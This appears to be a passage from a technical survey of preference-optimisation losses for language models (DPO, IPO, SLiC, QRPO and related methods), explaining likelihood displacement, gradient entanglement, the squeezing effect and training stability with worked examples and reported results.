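The ideal model and the correct V(x) give zero loss. They are the only solution if the data include every response the reference model could give, but no real dataset comes close. With one response per prompt, the loss is also zero if V(x) equals each reward and the language model has not changed. With only B and C from the example, any V above about −0.98 can give zero loss, so the constant is free again. A lower V would require the probabilities of B and C to add up to more than one. In practice, the value network has less freedom because it has to generalise across prompts and cannot easily memorise every reward.

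Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, using the UltraFeedback dataset of scored responses. With PaLM 2 as the judge, DRO beat KTO in 63.4% of comparisons on the smaller model and 57.5% on the larger one. They did not compare DRO with DPO.

They also tested how much a separate constant for each prompt contributes. In shorter runs on the smaller model, DRO had a win rate of 76.6% against the fine-tuned starting model. Replacing these constants with a single value for each batch reduced the win rate to 72.1%, so most of the improvement over the starting model remained.

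### Reward partitioning

Training a second network adds cost and another source of error. Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, remove it by estimating the partition function from the scored responses already in the dataset:

Ẑ(x) = sum over the dataset's responses to x of π₀(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β)

They then train each log-ratio towards r/β − log Ẑ(x). This requires several scored responses per prompt, which UltraFeedback has but many other datasets do not.

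The estimate is seriously flawed because its sum leaves out every response that is not in the dataset. If the dataset contains only B and C from the example, Ẑ is 0.374 instead of 1.733. The target probabilities become 0.803 for B and 0.197 for C, leaving nothing for A. The gap between the two log-ratios is still correct, but the targets now raise B's probability sharply when it should fall. The problem is worse with real responses, because their reference probabilities are tiny, which makes Ẑ tiny too. With β = 1, as in the main experiments, even bad responses then get a large positive target log-ratio. Faye and colleagues report that their models stayed close to the reference model, which is hard to reconcile with such targets, so their code may differ from the published formula.

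Faye and colleagues tested Flan-T5 models from 77 million to 2.85 billion parameters and three decoder-only models of 7 to 8 billion. On LLaMA-3-8B, with GPT-4o as the judge, their method, reward partitioning, beat DRO in 89.5% of comparisons on held-out UltraFeedback prompts. It won only 58.1% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, and 52.1% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. Removing the constant reduced the in-domain win rate against the fine-tuned model from 89.1% to 87.0%. They did not compare their method with DPO, so we can't tell from these results whether it is a good substitute for training on pairs.

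### QRPO and quantile rewards

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) changes the reward so that the partition function is known in advance. Matrenok and colleagues replace each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. A response that beats or equals 80% of them has a quantile reward q of 0.8. For responses from the reference model, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, provided that ties are rare. The average of e^(q/β) is then a simple integral with the same value for every prompt:

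Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

The loss is (q − β log Z − βu)². With β = 0.1, the threshold β log Z is about 0.77, so only the top 23% of reference responses should become more likely. A median response has a target log-ratio of −2.7, so its probability should fall to about a fifteenth of its original value. With β = 0.01, only the top 5% should become more likely.

Matrenok and colleagues observed this pattern in training. In one preference dataset, the chosen responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. With β = 0.1, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, while at β = 0.01 and below both became less likely. As in the example, many chosen responses became less likely even though QRPO gives each response an explicit target.

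QRPO still compares responses, but it does so before training. Developers sample between 1 and 20 responses per prompt from the reference model and score them, so they need a reward function that can score new text. With a single sample, the estimated quantile is 1 if the training response scored at least as well as that sample and 0 otherwise. Matrenok and colleagues used a single sample for their main results on Magpie-Air, one of the two chat datasets.

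They compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL, training 225 models with each method. REBEL is a useful control because it fits differences in log-ratios to differences in numerical rewards, so it is pairwise but does not reduce the rewards to labels. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers:

| Model and dataset | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
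|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

QRPO clearly beat DPO on Llama, but on Mistral it was 2.3 points ahead on one dataset and level on the other. Without the length adjustment, DPO was ahead on Mistral on both datasets, by 49.8% to 46.6% and by 39.0% to 36.7%. QRPO also scored higher than REBEL in every comparison, so its advantage over DPO probably does not come only from using numerical rewards. But the quantile transformation also changes the objective, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of treating responses separately.

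On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests a solution passes, the Llama model's average pass rate rose from 20.9% to 32.7% with QRPO, 30.2% with DPO and 26.1% with REBEL.

Matrenok and colleagues knew the constant but still could not fully control where the probability went. Their best chat results came from β = 0.0003, at which almost every training response has a negative target. The model then has to find better responses through generalisation, much as it does under DPO. These runs with small β improved rapidly and then deteriorated sharply. For training on many tasks at once, they recommend a larger β with several rounds of fresh samples.

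## Why can the preferred response become less likely during training?

The margin between the preferred and rejected responses can grow while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. This often happens in practice. The two responses depend on the same parameters, so an update that makes the rejected response less likely can also make the preferred one less likely. How much this matters depends on which responses become more likely instead.

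Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this effect likelihood displacement, which they define as a fall in the average log-probability of a dataset's chosen responses while the loss goes down. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers that report it for DPO. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that DPO also lowered the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected responses on a held-out test set. *ACPO* (2026) found that, in a vision-language model trained with DPO, the chosen log-ratio rose briefly and then fell markedly after step 1,000.

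### Independent scores and shared parameters

Imagine a model that stores a separate adjustable score for every possible response. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing e^score for each response by the sum of e^score over all responses. That sum affects both log-probabilities equally and cancels in the margin, so only the scores of the two labelled responses matter. A small gradient step of size ε on the margin adds ε to the chosen score, subtracts ε from the rejected score and leaves the others alone. If the current probabilities are π⁺ and π⁻, the log-probabilities change by about

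chosen: +ε(1 − π⁺ + π⁻)

rejected: −ε(1 + π⁺ − π⁻)

With one pair and independent scores, a small step that widens the margin cannot cause displacement. It always makes the chosen response more likely, because π⁺ is below one, and the rejected response less likely. For example, with a chosen probability of 0.2, a rejected probability of 0.1 and a step of 0.1, the chosen log-probability rises by 0.09 and the rejected one falls by 0.11.

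*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tracked the likelihoods of several responses to the same prompt in real models. When the responses were independent, one gradient step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a negligible effect on an unrelated third response. Similar responses affect each other's likelihoods, which the paper calls semantic spillover and proposes as a possible cause of displacement.

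This can happen in a model with three possible answers whose scores all depend on one parameter, h. The score is h for "No", 2h for "Never" and −h for "Yes", so at h = 0 each answer has a probability of 33%. Suppose the model is trained to prefer "No" over "Never". The margin between them is h − 2h = −h, so training can increase it only by lowering h, which lowers both their scores and raises the score for "Yes". At h = −0.3 the probabilities are 28% for "No", 21% for "Never" and 51% for "Yes". The margin has grown, but the preferred answer has become less likely and its opposite more likely.

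Language models have billions of parameters and far more freedom than this, but they also compute the scores of all tokens from one shared internal state. When that state changes, the scores of similar tokens tend to change in similar ways.

### The equations for one pair

Chen, Wu and colleagues describe the general case with two equations. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, and let w⁺ and w⁻ be the update weights from earlier. ‖g⁺‖ is the length, or norm, of a gradient, and ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is the inner product of the two gradients, which is positive when they point in similar directions. If training takes very small steps on a single pair, the log-probabilities change at these rates:

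chosen: w⁺‖g⁺‖² − w⁻⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩

rejected: w⁺⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − w⁻‖g⁻‖²

In the chosen response's rate of change, the term w⁺‖g⁺‖² is the direct effect of raising that response, and w⁻⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is the side effect of lowering the rejected one. The same two effects apply in reverse to the rejected response. Training lowers it directly, but raising the chosen response also tends to raise it.

Suppose that the chosen gradient has a norm of 1, the rejected gradient a norm of 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. The inner product is then 1 × 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The outcome depends on the weights:

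| Update | w⁺ | w⁻ | Chosen response | Rejected response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen-only training | 1 | 0 | +1.0 | +1.2 | −0.2 |
| Equal weights, as in DPO and IPO | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | −2.8 | +2.6 |
| Chosen weight twice as large | 2 | 1 | +0.8 | −1.6 | +2.4 |
| Chosen weight five times as large | 5 | 1 | +3.8 | +2.0 | +1.8 |

When the chosen and rejected responses are weighted equally, both become less likely and the margin between them grows. Training only on the chosen response avoids this drop in likelihood, but it raises the likelihood of the rejected response faster than that of the chosen one, which slightly shrinks the margin.

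When the cosine ρ is positive, training lowers the rejected response without lowering the chosen one if

ρ‖g⁻‖/‖g⁺‖ ≤ w⁺/w⁻ ≤ (1/ρ)‖g⁻‖/‖g⁺‖

Chen, Wu and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. In the example it runs from 1.2 to 3.33. The original SLiC-HF loss has a weight ratio of 1 + λ while its hinge is active, where λ is the weight on the likelihood term. A λ between 0.2 and 2.33 would therefore put the loss inside the band, provided that the likelihood term's target is the chosen response.

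The range of weight ratios that makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely narrows as the two responses' gradients align. Its upper limit is 1/ρ² times its lower limit, where ρ is the cosine between the gradients. That factor is 2.8 at a cosine of 0.6 and 1.2 at 0.9. If the cosine is zero or negative, any positive weights will have both effects.

With equal weights, the chosen response becomes less likely when the cosine between the two gradients is greater than ‖g⁺‖/‖g⁻‖, which is 0.5 in the example. Because a cosine cannot exceed 1, this happens only if the rejected gradient is larger, however similar the gradients' directions are. When the norms are equal, a weight ratio of 1 is at the centre of the band, however narrow the band is. A response's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, and unlikely tokens have larger gradients at the output layer, so a long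 or improbable rejected response makes displacement more likely.

### Separate losses in the same equations

A separate loss doesn't remove the inner product, but it can let the weight ratio change during training. DIL-BCE gives both responses a weight of 0.5 at the start, so in the example it first lowers the likelihood of both, just as DPO does. DPO's ratio stays at 1, but DIL-BCE's ratio rises because the rejected response's weight shrinks as that response becomes less likely. If the gradients stay the same, the ratio reaches 1.2 when the rejected log-ratio is about −0.3, and the likelihood of the chosen response stops falling.

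Chen, Wu and colleagues saw both patterns when they measured gradients and log-probabilities while training Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. DIL-BCE kept its weight ratio inside the band and made the rejected response less likely while preserving the likelihood of the chosen one. On Pythia-2.8B, DPO and IPO frequently made both responses less likely. CPO, which adds a likelihood term to a loss similar to DPO's, had less similar gradients and therefore a wide band, but its ratio often reached or exceeded the upper limit, and both responses became more likely.

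DDRO, a separate loss that estimates the ratio between two probability distributions, also fell outside the band on the same Pythia model and failed to preserve the likelihood of the chosen response. The class of a loss therefore does not by itself determine whether the chosen response becomes less likely.

The equations are most useful for predicting when each log-probability rises or falls, because actual training takes larger steps than the equations assume, on batches of many pairs, and usually with an optimiser that rescales the gradient. Chen, Wu and colleagues present the equations for this purpose and do not claim to predict the exact course of each log-probability.

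### Gradient entanglement

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) presented an earlier, equal-weights version of this analysis. It introduced the term "gradient entanglement" to describe how the change in each response's likelihood depends on the other's gradient. For DPO, the margin's rate of change is proportional to ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative. The chosen response becomes more likely only if the inner product of g⁺ and g⁻ is below ‖g⁺‖², and the rejected response becomes less likely only if it is below ‖g⁻‖². At most one of these conditions can fail, so both likelihoods may fall or both may rise, but the chosen response's likelihood cannot fall while the rejected one's rises.

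Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B on Reddit summaries with ten different losses and tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses on evaluation data. DPO and R-DPO, a version with a length penalty, lowered the log-probabilities of both responses. SimPO and IPO lowered the average log-probability per token of both. The IPO runs used a common implementation that averages over tokens, so they do not directly test the IPO formula given earlier. Four losses with an explicit term for the chosen response (CPO, DPOP, RRHF and SLiC-HF) consistently raised its log-probability. SPPO, which pulls each response towards its own target, raised the log-probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one.

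These directions are consistent with the weight ratios. They also show that the margin can grow even when the rejected response becomes more likely. This is a poor result for safety training, where the main aim may be to stop the model from producing the rejected response.

### Why shared wording causes trouble

Yuan and colleagues tested whether wording shared by the two responses could be a source of the similar gradients. They used GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, and short sentiment labels. In one dataset, each response was just "Positive" or "Negative". In the other two, both responses followed the label with the same words, either "sentiment" or "sentiment based on my judgement". The log-probability of the chosen response rose only in the single-word dataset, and it fell furthest in the dataset with the longest shared ending.

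The preferred response can become less likely because of the words that come after the two responses differ. Both responses continue with "sentiment", so training pushes its probability up after "Positive" and down after "Negative". These contexts are similar, so the two updates largely act on the same parameters. If the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.8 after "Negative", the upward push on its score is proportional to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the downward push to 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If both pushes acted on the same score, the net push would be −0.1. "Positive" becomes more likely, but every shared word after it can lose probability, and in a long response these losses can outweigh the gain.

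Yuan and colleagues proved this for a simplified model in which the chosen context already predicts the shared words better. They also measured the gradients of individual words in GPT-2. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product, while those for some identical words had a cosine similarity close to 1.

The probability of the chosen response fell in both datasets with shared endings, even though the measured gradients satisfied the inequality that predicts a rise. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose. The experiment still supports the link between shared wording and displacement.

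### Displacement with a single token

Shared wording cannot fully explain displacement, because Razin and colleagues also found it in one-token responses. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. After one epoch of fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single random prompt, repeating this ten times for each pair of tokens. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs.

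| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no" and "yes", "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
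| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", "maybe", "no", "never" |

When the chosen and rejected tokens were opposites, the probability lost by the chosen token moved mainly to other spellings of the same answer, with different capitalisation or a space in front. When the two tokens had similar meanings, as with "No" and "Never", some of it moved to the opposite answer. Results were similar with IPO and in models without the initial fine-tuning.

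This appears to contradict Yuan and colleagues, who found that a chosen response of a single token becomes more likely and proved it for a simplified case. But their proof freezes the model's internal state and trains only the last layer, where each token has its own weights. For one prompt, this is the same as giving every token an independent score. Razin and colleagues also let the internal state change, so the tokens share parameters again. The GPT-2 experiment trained a real model, but "Positive" and "Negative" are opposites, so its result doesn't show that the chosen token becomes more likely for every pair of single tokens.

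In Razin and colleagues' analysis, a token's score is the inner product of its vector, called an unembedding, and the model's internal state, called the hidden embedding. Training on the margin moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This also raises the score of any other token whose vector points in that direction. If the chosen and rejected vectors are similar, their difference may reflect little of their shared meaning and may even point towards the opposite answer, as in the model with one parameter.

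### Predicting which pairs cause displacement

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The score's formula resembles the equal-weights condition, under which that probability falls when ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁺‖² is positive. But the score uses hidden embeddings instead of full gradients, so developers can compute it by running the model once over the data, without any training.

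Razin and colleagues tested the score by ranking the pairs in UltraFeedback and taking five groups of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. They trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on each group separately. In every model, the chosen log-probability fell more for groups with higher scores. It rose for the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had proposed as a predictor, did not identify the harmful groups, and neither did the similarity of the two final hidden embeddings. Experiments with AlpacaFarm data and with IPO gave similar results.

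The score also depends on response length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings were positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. In pairs with high scores, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. This fits the role of the gradient norms in the equations. "Similarity" in this measure therefore reflects length as well as wording or meaning.

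Razin and colleagues show that training on other prompts can further lower the probability of a chosen response, for instance when the same text is the rejected response to another prompt. A chosen response may therefore become less likely during training on a larger dataset, even if training on its pair alone would not have this effect.

### Safety training that reduced refusals

The clearest case of harm comes from an attempt to make models refuse unsafe requests more often. Razin and colleagues started with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused many such requests. They sampled two responses from each model for every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. If both responses were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose between them. The researchers then used DPO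 to train each model on its own pairs.

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and they fell similarly on the test prompts. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Much of the DPO training therefore went into separating one refusal from another, as with "No" and "Never", and probability moved from refusals to answers that complied with the request.

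Two control experiments support this explanation. Pairs in which both responses were of the same kind tended to have higher length-adjusted CHES scores than pairs with one of each. When Razin and colleagues used responses from various other models, labeled by human raters, the chosen responses became more likely and the refusal rate did not drop.

The model generated the responses in the harmful dataset, so starting with on-policy data does not prevent displacement. But the experiment is extreme because all the training prompts were unsafe and most of the pairs contrasted two acceptable answers. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is frequently harmless in that setting.

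### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024) found in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that pushing down an already unlikely token mainly raises the probability of the most likely token, while the tokens in between become less likely. They call this the squeezing effect.

It occurs even with independent scores if the loss contains only a push-down term. The gradient step lowers the rejected token's score by an amount proportional to one minus its probability. It raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability, so likely tokens get the biggest boost. Here is one step of size 1 for four tokens:

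| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Lowering D's probability frees less than one percentage point, but A gains more than ten, nearly all of it from B and C. B loses almost a third of its probability, even if it is the response that developers want. Lowering A's probability instead raises the probabilities of B, C and D.

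Ren and Sutherland prove two parts of this effect for a single softmax prediction. The probability of the rejected token always falls, and the probability of the token that was most likely among the rest always rises. The other parts are tendencies. The effect is usually stronger when the distribution is already concentrated on a few tokens and when the rejected token is very unlikely. DPO makes the rejected response less likely, so the problem could grow as training continues.

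DPO pushes the rejected response down and the chosen response up. At the first token where the two responses differ, the preceding text is the same and the weights are equal, so the upward push cancels the squeezing caused by the downward push. This is why the chosen response always rose in the model with independent scores. After that token, the preceding text differs between the two responses, so the cancellation is no longer exact. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that this makes the effect more complicated, so they tested it on real models.

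Researchers trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models of 0.5 and 1.8 billion on 5,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the original pair and of many other texts, including paraphrases and answers to other questions. During DPO, none of the responses they tracked became more likely. Paraphrases of the chosen response lost probability faster than the chosen response itself, but more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected one.

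To find the missing probability, they went through the chosen response token by token and recorded the log-probability of whichever token the model rated most likely at each position. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. By comparison, fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the chosen response from −130 to −90. DPO had made the model much more certain of its top next tokens, even where the chosen response continued differently. The model would not necessarily write these tokens in sequence, because each prediction was based on the preceding words of the chosen response. The total therefore measures how concentrated the predictions became, but does not identify a particular response that became more likely.

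Ren and Sutherland also tested whether the effect damages output. Before DPO, they fine-tuned a model on both the chosen and rejected responses to make the rejected ones more likely. This model won only 47% of comparisons with the ordinary one before DPO, but after four epochs of DPO it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. This supports the explanation, although the extra fine-tuning may also help in other ways.

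The squeezing effect moves probability to tokens that are already likely, while the unembedding analysis predicts that it moves to tokens whose vectors point away from the rejected token's vector and towards the chosen token's. Training changes both the last layer and the internal state of a real model, so both effects can operate at once.

### Later work on the causes

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms these effects and narrows down when they occur. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a DPO step can move probability to a third response that was already likely before preference training. If fine-tuning left the model confident in a wrong answer, DPO can therefore make that answer more likely even if it never appears in the preference data.

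Some of this work identifies a narrower cause than Yuan and colleagues, who treat entanglement as inherent in margin-based losses. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on vision-language models, attributes squeezing to rejected responses that the model already ranks far below the chosen one. DPO gives such pairs less weight, but the paper argues that the push-down gradient is often still too large and noisy. It concludes that squeezing results from failing to control this gradient, not from a flaw in preference optimisation itself. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) similarly argues for weakening the push-down term only when the rejected response has become extremely unlikely, since many rejected responses are still informative.

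These positions are compatible because a loss on the margin permits displacement, but whether it occurs depends on the gradients, which depend on the model and the pairs. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the groups with low CHES scores had no displacement on average under ordinary DPO.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a significant part of the fall in likelihood comes from a few outlier tokens whose probabilities drop sharply. Two responses can therefore have the same total fall when every token in one becomes slightly less likely and a single token in the other becomes nearly impossible.

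*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes an earlier argument that the fall is unavoidable. The log-ratio averaged over responses from the reference model equals minus a KL divergence, so this average can never be positive. Any change to the model therefore makes the reference model's responses less likely on average. If developers fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses, it will tend to produce similar ones, so we can expect the chosen responses to become somewhat less likely too.

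But this average also includes the rejected responses. In the earlier example with three responses, the ideal model's average log-ratio was −0.25, yet the best response still became more likely. The argument explains why chosen responses often become less likely, but this would be inevitable only if they were representative of everything the reference model writes.

### Harmless and harmful falls

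A drop in the log-probability of one exact text often matters little. Suppose a chosen response of 200 tokens falls from −140 to −160. It is now about 500 million times less likely, but the average probability per token (the geometric mean) has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.45. The model would almost never have produced that exact text even before training, so users will not notice the change if the probability moves to equally good paraphrases.

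A drop in the preferred response's likelihood is sometimes an improvement, as in the three-response example, where a better answer existed outside the pair. This is most plausible when both responses are mediocre samples from the model itself. Chen, Wu and colleagues accept that preserving the preferred response's likelihood is "not universally optimal", although they consider it a sensible aim after fine-tuning.

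The case for preserving the chosen response's probability is stronger when that response is close to the best available answer. Yuan and colleagues give as examples human solutions to mathematics or coding problems, and responses that a stronger model wrote to teach a weaker one. Developers want the model to imitate such responses, and any probability they lose is more likely to go to worse ones.

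Mathematics and reasoning tasks are also risky because few responses are correct. Changing one number can make a solution wrong, whereas a chat response usually has many acceptable paraphrases. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four papers in which DPO tended to reduce performance on such tasks, and suggests displacement as a reason. This is plausible, but accuracy and log-probability can fall during the same run without one causing the other.

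A model can lose ability even when the chosen response's likelihood stays stable. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studied a length-normalised form of DPO with an added fine-tuning term. The chosen response's reward, which is its scaled log-ratio, stayed between −0.072 and +0.052, while the rejected response's reward fell to −14.2. The model still got worse at some tasks. Nearly all of the margin between the two rewards came from pushing the rejected response down, which is consistent with squeezing, but the paper does not identify what caused the loss.

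Developers therefore need to read what the model writes as well as check the two log-probabilities. In the refusal experiment, the log-probabilities showed that the chosen refusals had become less likely, but new samples were needed to tell whether the model had switched to different refusals or started to comply.

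## How do DPO, IPO and SLiC differ in stability from one another?

The three losses differ in how they treat the margin between the chosen and rejected responses once the chosen one is ahead. DPO keeps widening the margin with ever smaller updates, SLiC stops widening it at a threshold, and IPO shrinks it if it exceeds a target. IPO was the most stable in experiments that followed whole training runs, but all three reached similar peak performance when tuned well. None of them controls how much probability goes to responses outside the labelled pairs.

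### A family of losses on the margin

DPO, IPO and SLiC all apply a classification loss to the margin m, so Tang and colleagues write them in the common form f(βm), where f sets the shape of the loss. They call this family generalized preference optimization (GPO). Other classification losses give new members of the family, and Tang and colleagues tested three of them:

- the exponential loss, e^(−z)
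- the truncated quadratic loss, max(0, 1 − z)², which is IPO's loss without the rise beyond the target
- the Savage loss, 1/(1 + e^z)², which is less sensitive to outliers

The update weight on both responses is −βf′(βm), where f′ is the slope of f. The slope must be negative at zero for training to begin by widening the margin. DPO, IPO and SLiC all use a convex f, so the weight never increases as the margin grows.

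Near the start of training, the smooth losses in this family are almost interchangeable. Tang and colleagues show that for small margins each one approximates IPO's squared loss, with β multiplied by |f″(0)/f′(0)|, where f is the loss as a function of β times the margin. For DPO this factor is ½, so DPO with β = 0.1 initially behaves like IPO with a target margin of 20. The approximation does not work for SLiC because its hinge loss is linear around zero.

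### When the pushing stops

At larger margins, the shapes lead to very different updates. The table gives the weight on both responses for the settings used earlier:

| Loss | Margin 0 | Margin 10 | Margin 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.027 | 0.0007 |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 (target 5) | 10 | −10 | −90 |
| SLiC, δ = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As with the earlier weights, these can be compared only within a row. DPO's weight falls to about half its starting value at a margin of 10 and to about 1% at 50, but never reaches zero.

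DPO keeps pushing the two responses apart, but only weakly. With plain gradient descent on one pair, and if the model's gradients stay the same, the margin eventually grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. With β = 0.1, each doubling of the training time adds about 7 to the margin. But language-model training usually uses optimisers such as Adam or RMSProp, which divide the gradient by a running average of its recent size, and this division can cancel much of the slowdown.

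IPO has a weakness at negative margins. At a margin of −10, DPO's weight is 0.073 and SLiC's is still 1, but IPO's is 30, three times its starting value. If a rater mislabelled a pair and the model has learned the correct order from other data, IPO gives that pair unusually strong influence.

### When raters always agree

Azar and colleagues designed IPO to fix a problem that DPO has when raters always prefer response A to response B. The Bradley-Terry model can only give A a 100% chance of winning if the gap between the two rewards is infinite. With an infinite gap, the optimal language model gives B a probability of zero, so the KL penalty has no effect on the result, however large its weight β is.

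The problem grows gradually as agreement increases. If a share p of raters prefers the chosen response, DPO's average loss is lowest at a margin of log[p/(1 − p)]/β and IPO's at (2p − 1)/(2τ). With the same settings as before, the best margins are:

| Raters who prefer the chosen response | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | Anything from −1 to 1 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 | 1 |
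| 100% | No limit | 5.0 | 1 or more |

IPO's ideal margin cannot exceed 1/(2τ), so the coefficient τ limits it even when raters are unanimous. For example, if the reference model gives two responses equal probability and all raters prefer the same one, the ideal IPO model gives that response a probability of 62% at τ = 1 and 51% at τ = 10. The ideal DPO model gives it 100% whatever the coefficient. SLiC also limits the margin, but its ideal margin is the same whether 80% or 99% of raters prefer a response.

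RLHF uses the same labels but is less prone to this problem. Azar and colleagues point out that developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite and preserves the effect of the KL penalty. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

### Finite data and early stopping

Tang and colleagues expect DPO to behave reasonably well in practice because raters rarely agree completely. But many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair counts as unanimous. Even with three labels per pair and a true preference of 80% for one response, all three raters agree 52% of the time, so most pairs still look deterministic.

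Whether this causes trouble depends on how well the model can memorise individual pairs. Suppose it cannot tell 100 similar pairs apart, and raters labelled 80 one way and 20 the other. The best DPO margin for the group is 13.9, as if 100 raters had judged a single pair. A model that memorises each pair can widen all 100 margins without limit. Large models and repeated passes over the data make memorisation easier.

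The argument also applies only to the end point of training, which no real run reaches. Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can limit this kind of overfitting. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) treat early stopping as a limit on how far the model's parameters can move from their starting values. DPO's lack of an optimum therefore matters only if the margins become harmful before developers stop the run.

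Azar and colleagues trained models with three possible responses on three comparisons, in which A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. After 18,000 steps with Adam, DPO had moved essentially all the probability to A at every value of the penalty coefficient τ they tried. IPO stayed close to the uniform reference model when the penalty was strong. At τ = 1, for example, IPO's loss is lowest when A, B and C have probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%.

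Tang and colleagues repeated this test with their six losses. DPO, the exponential loss and the Savage loss converged to A with β = 1, while IPO, SLiC and the truncated quadratic loss stayed closer to the reference model. The results confirm the mathematics, but these models have an independent score for each response and are trained on the same three comparisons thousands of times.

### Similar peaks after tuning

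Tang and colleagues studied language models under controlled conditions by replacing human raters with a preference model of 11 billion parameters. This model relabelled a summarisation dataset and later judged the trained models, so training and evaluation used the same preferences. The trained models had 110 million parameters, according to the paper's appendix. Tang and colleagues trained them for 20,000 steps with each loss and a range of β values, and checked them every 2,000 steps.

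For all six losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the fine-tuned model grew. This is over-optimisation, in which further training on the preference signal makes the responses worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the same pattern for RLHF in 2023. The six losses reached similar peak win rates at similar KL divergences.

The best value of β was around 1 for IPO and its truncated version, the truncated quadratic loss, and around 10 for most of the other losses. At large values of β, IPO and the truncated loss had the lowest KL divergence, SLiC was in the middle, and DPO was among the highest. Unlike the truncated loss, IPO pulls the margin back when it exceeds the target. The two still behaved alike, so this pull is probably not the main source of IPO's stability.

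Tang and colleagues also trained 700-million-parameter models on the original human labels and used PaLM 2 as the judge. All the losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and their win rates were similar. Choosing β well mattered more than choosing the loss. Papers define β differently, so it helps to check the definition before copying a value. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), for example, weights IPO's KL penalty by 1/β, so a larger β there means weaker regularisation.

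### Over-optimisation at three model sizes

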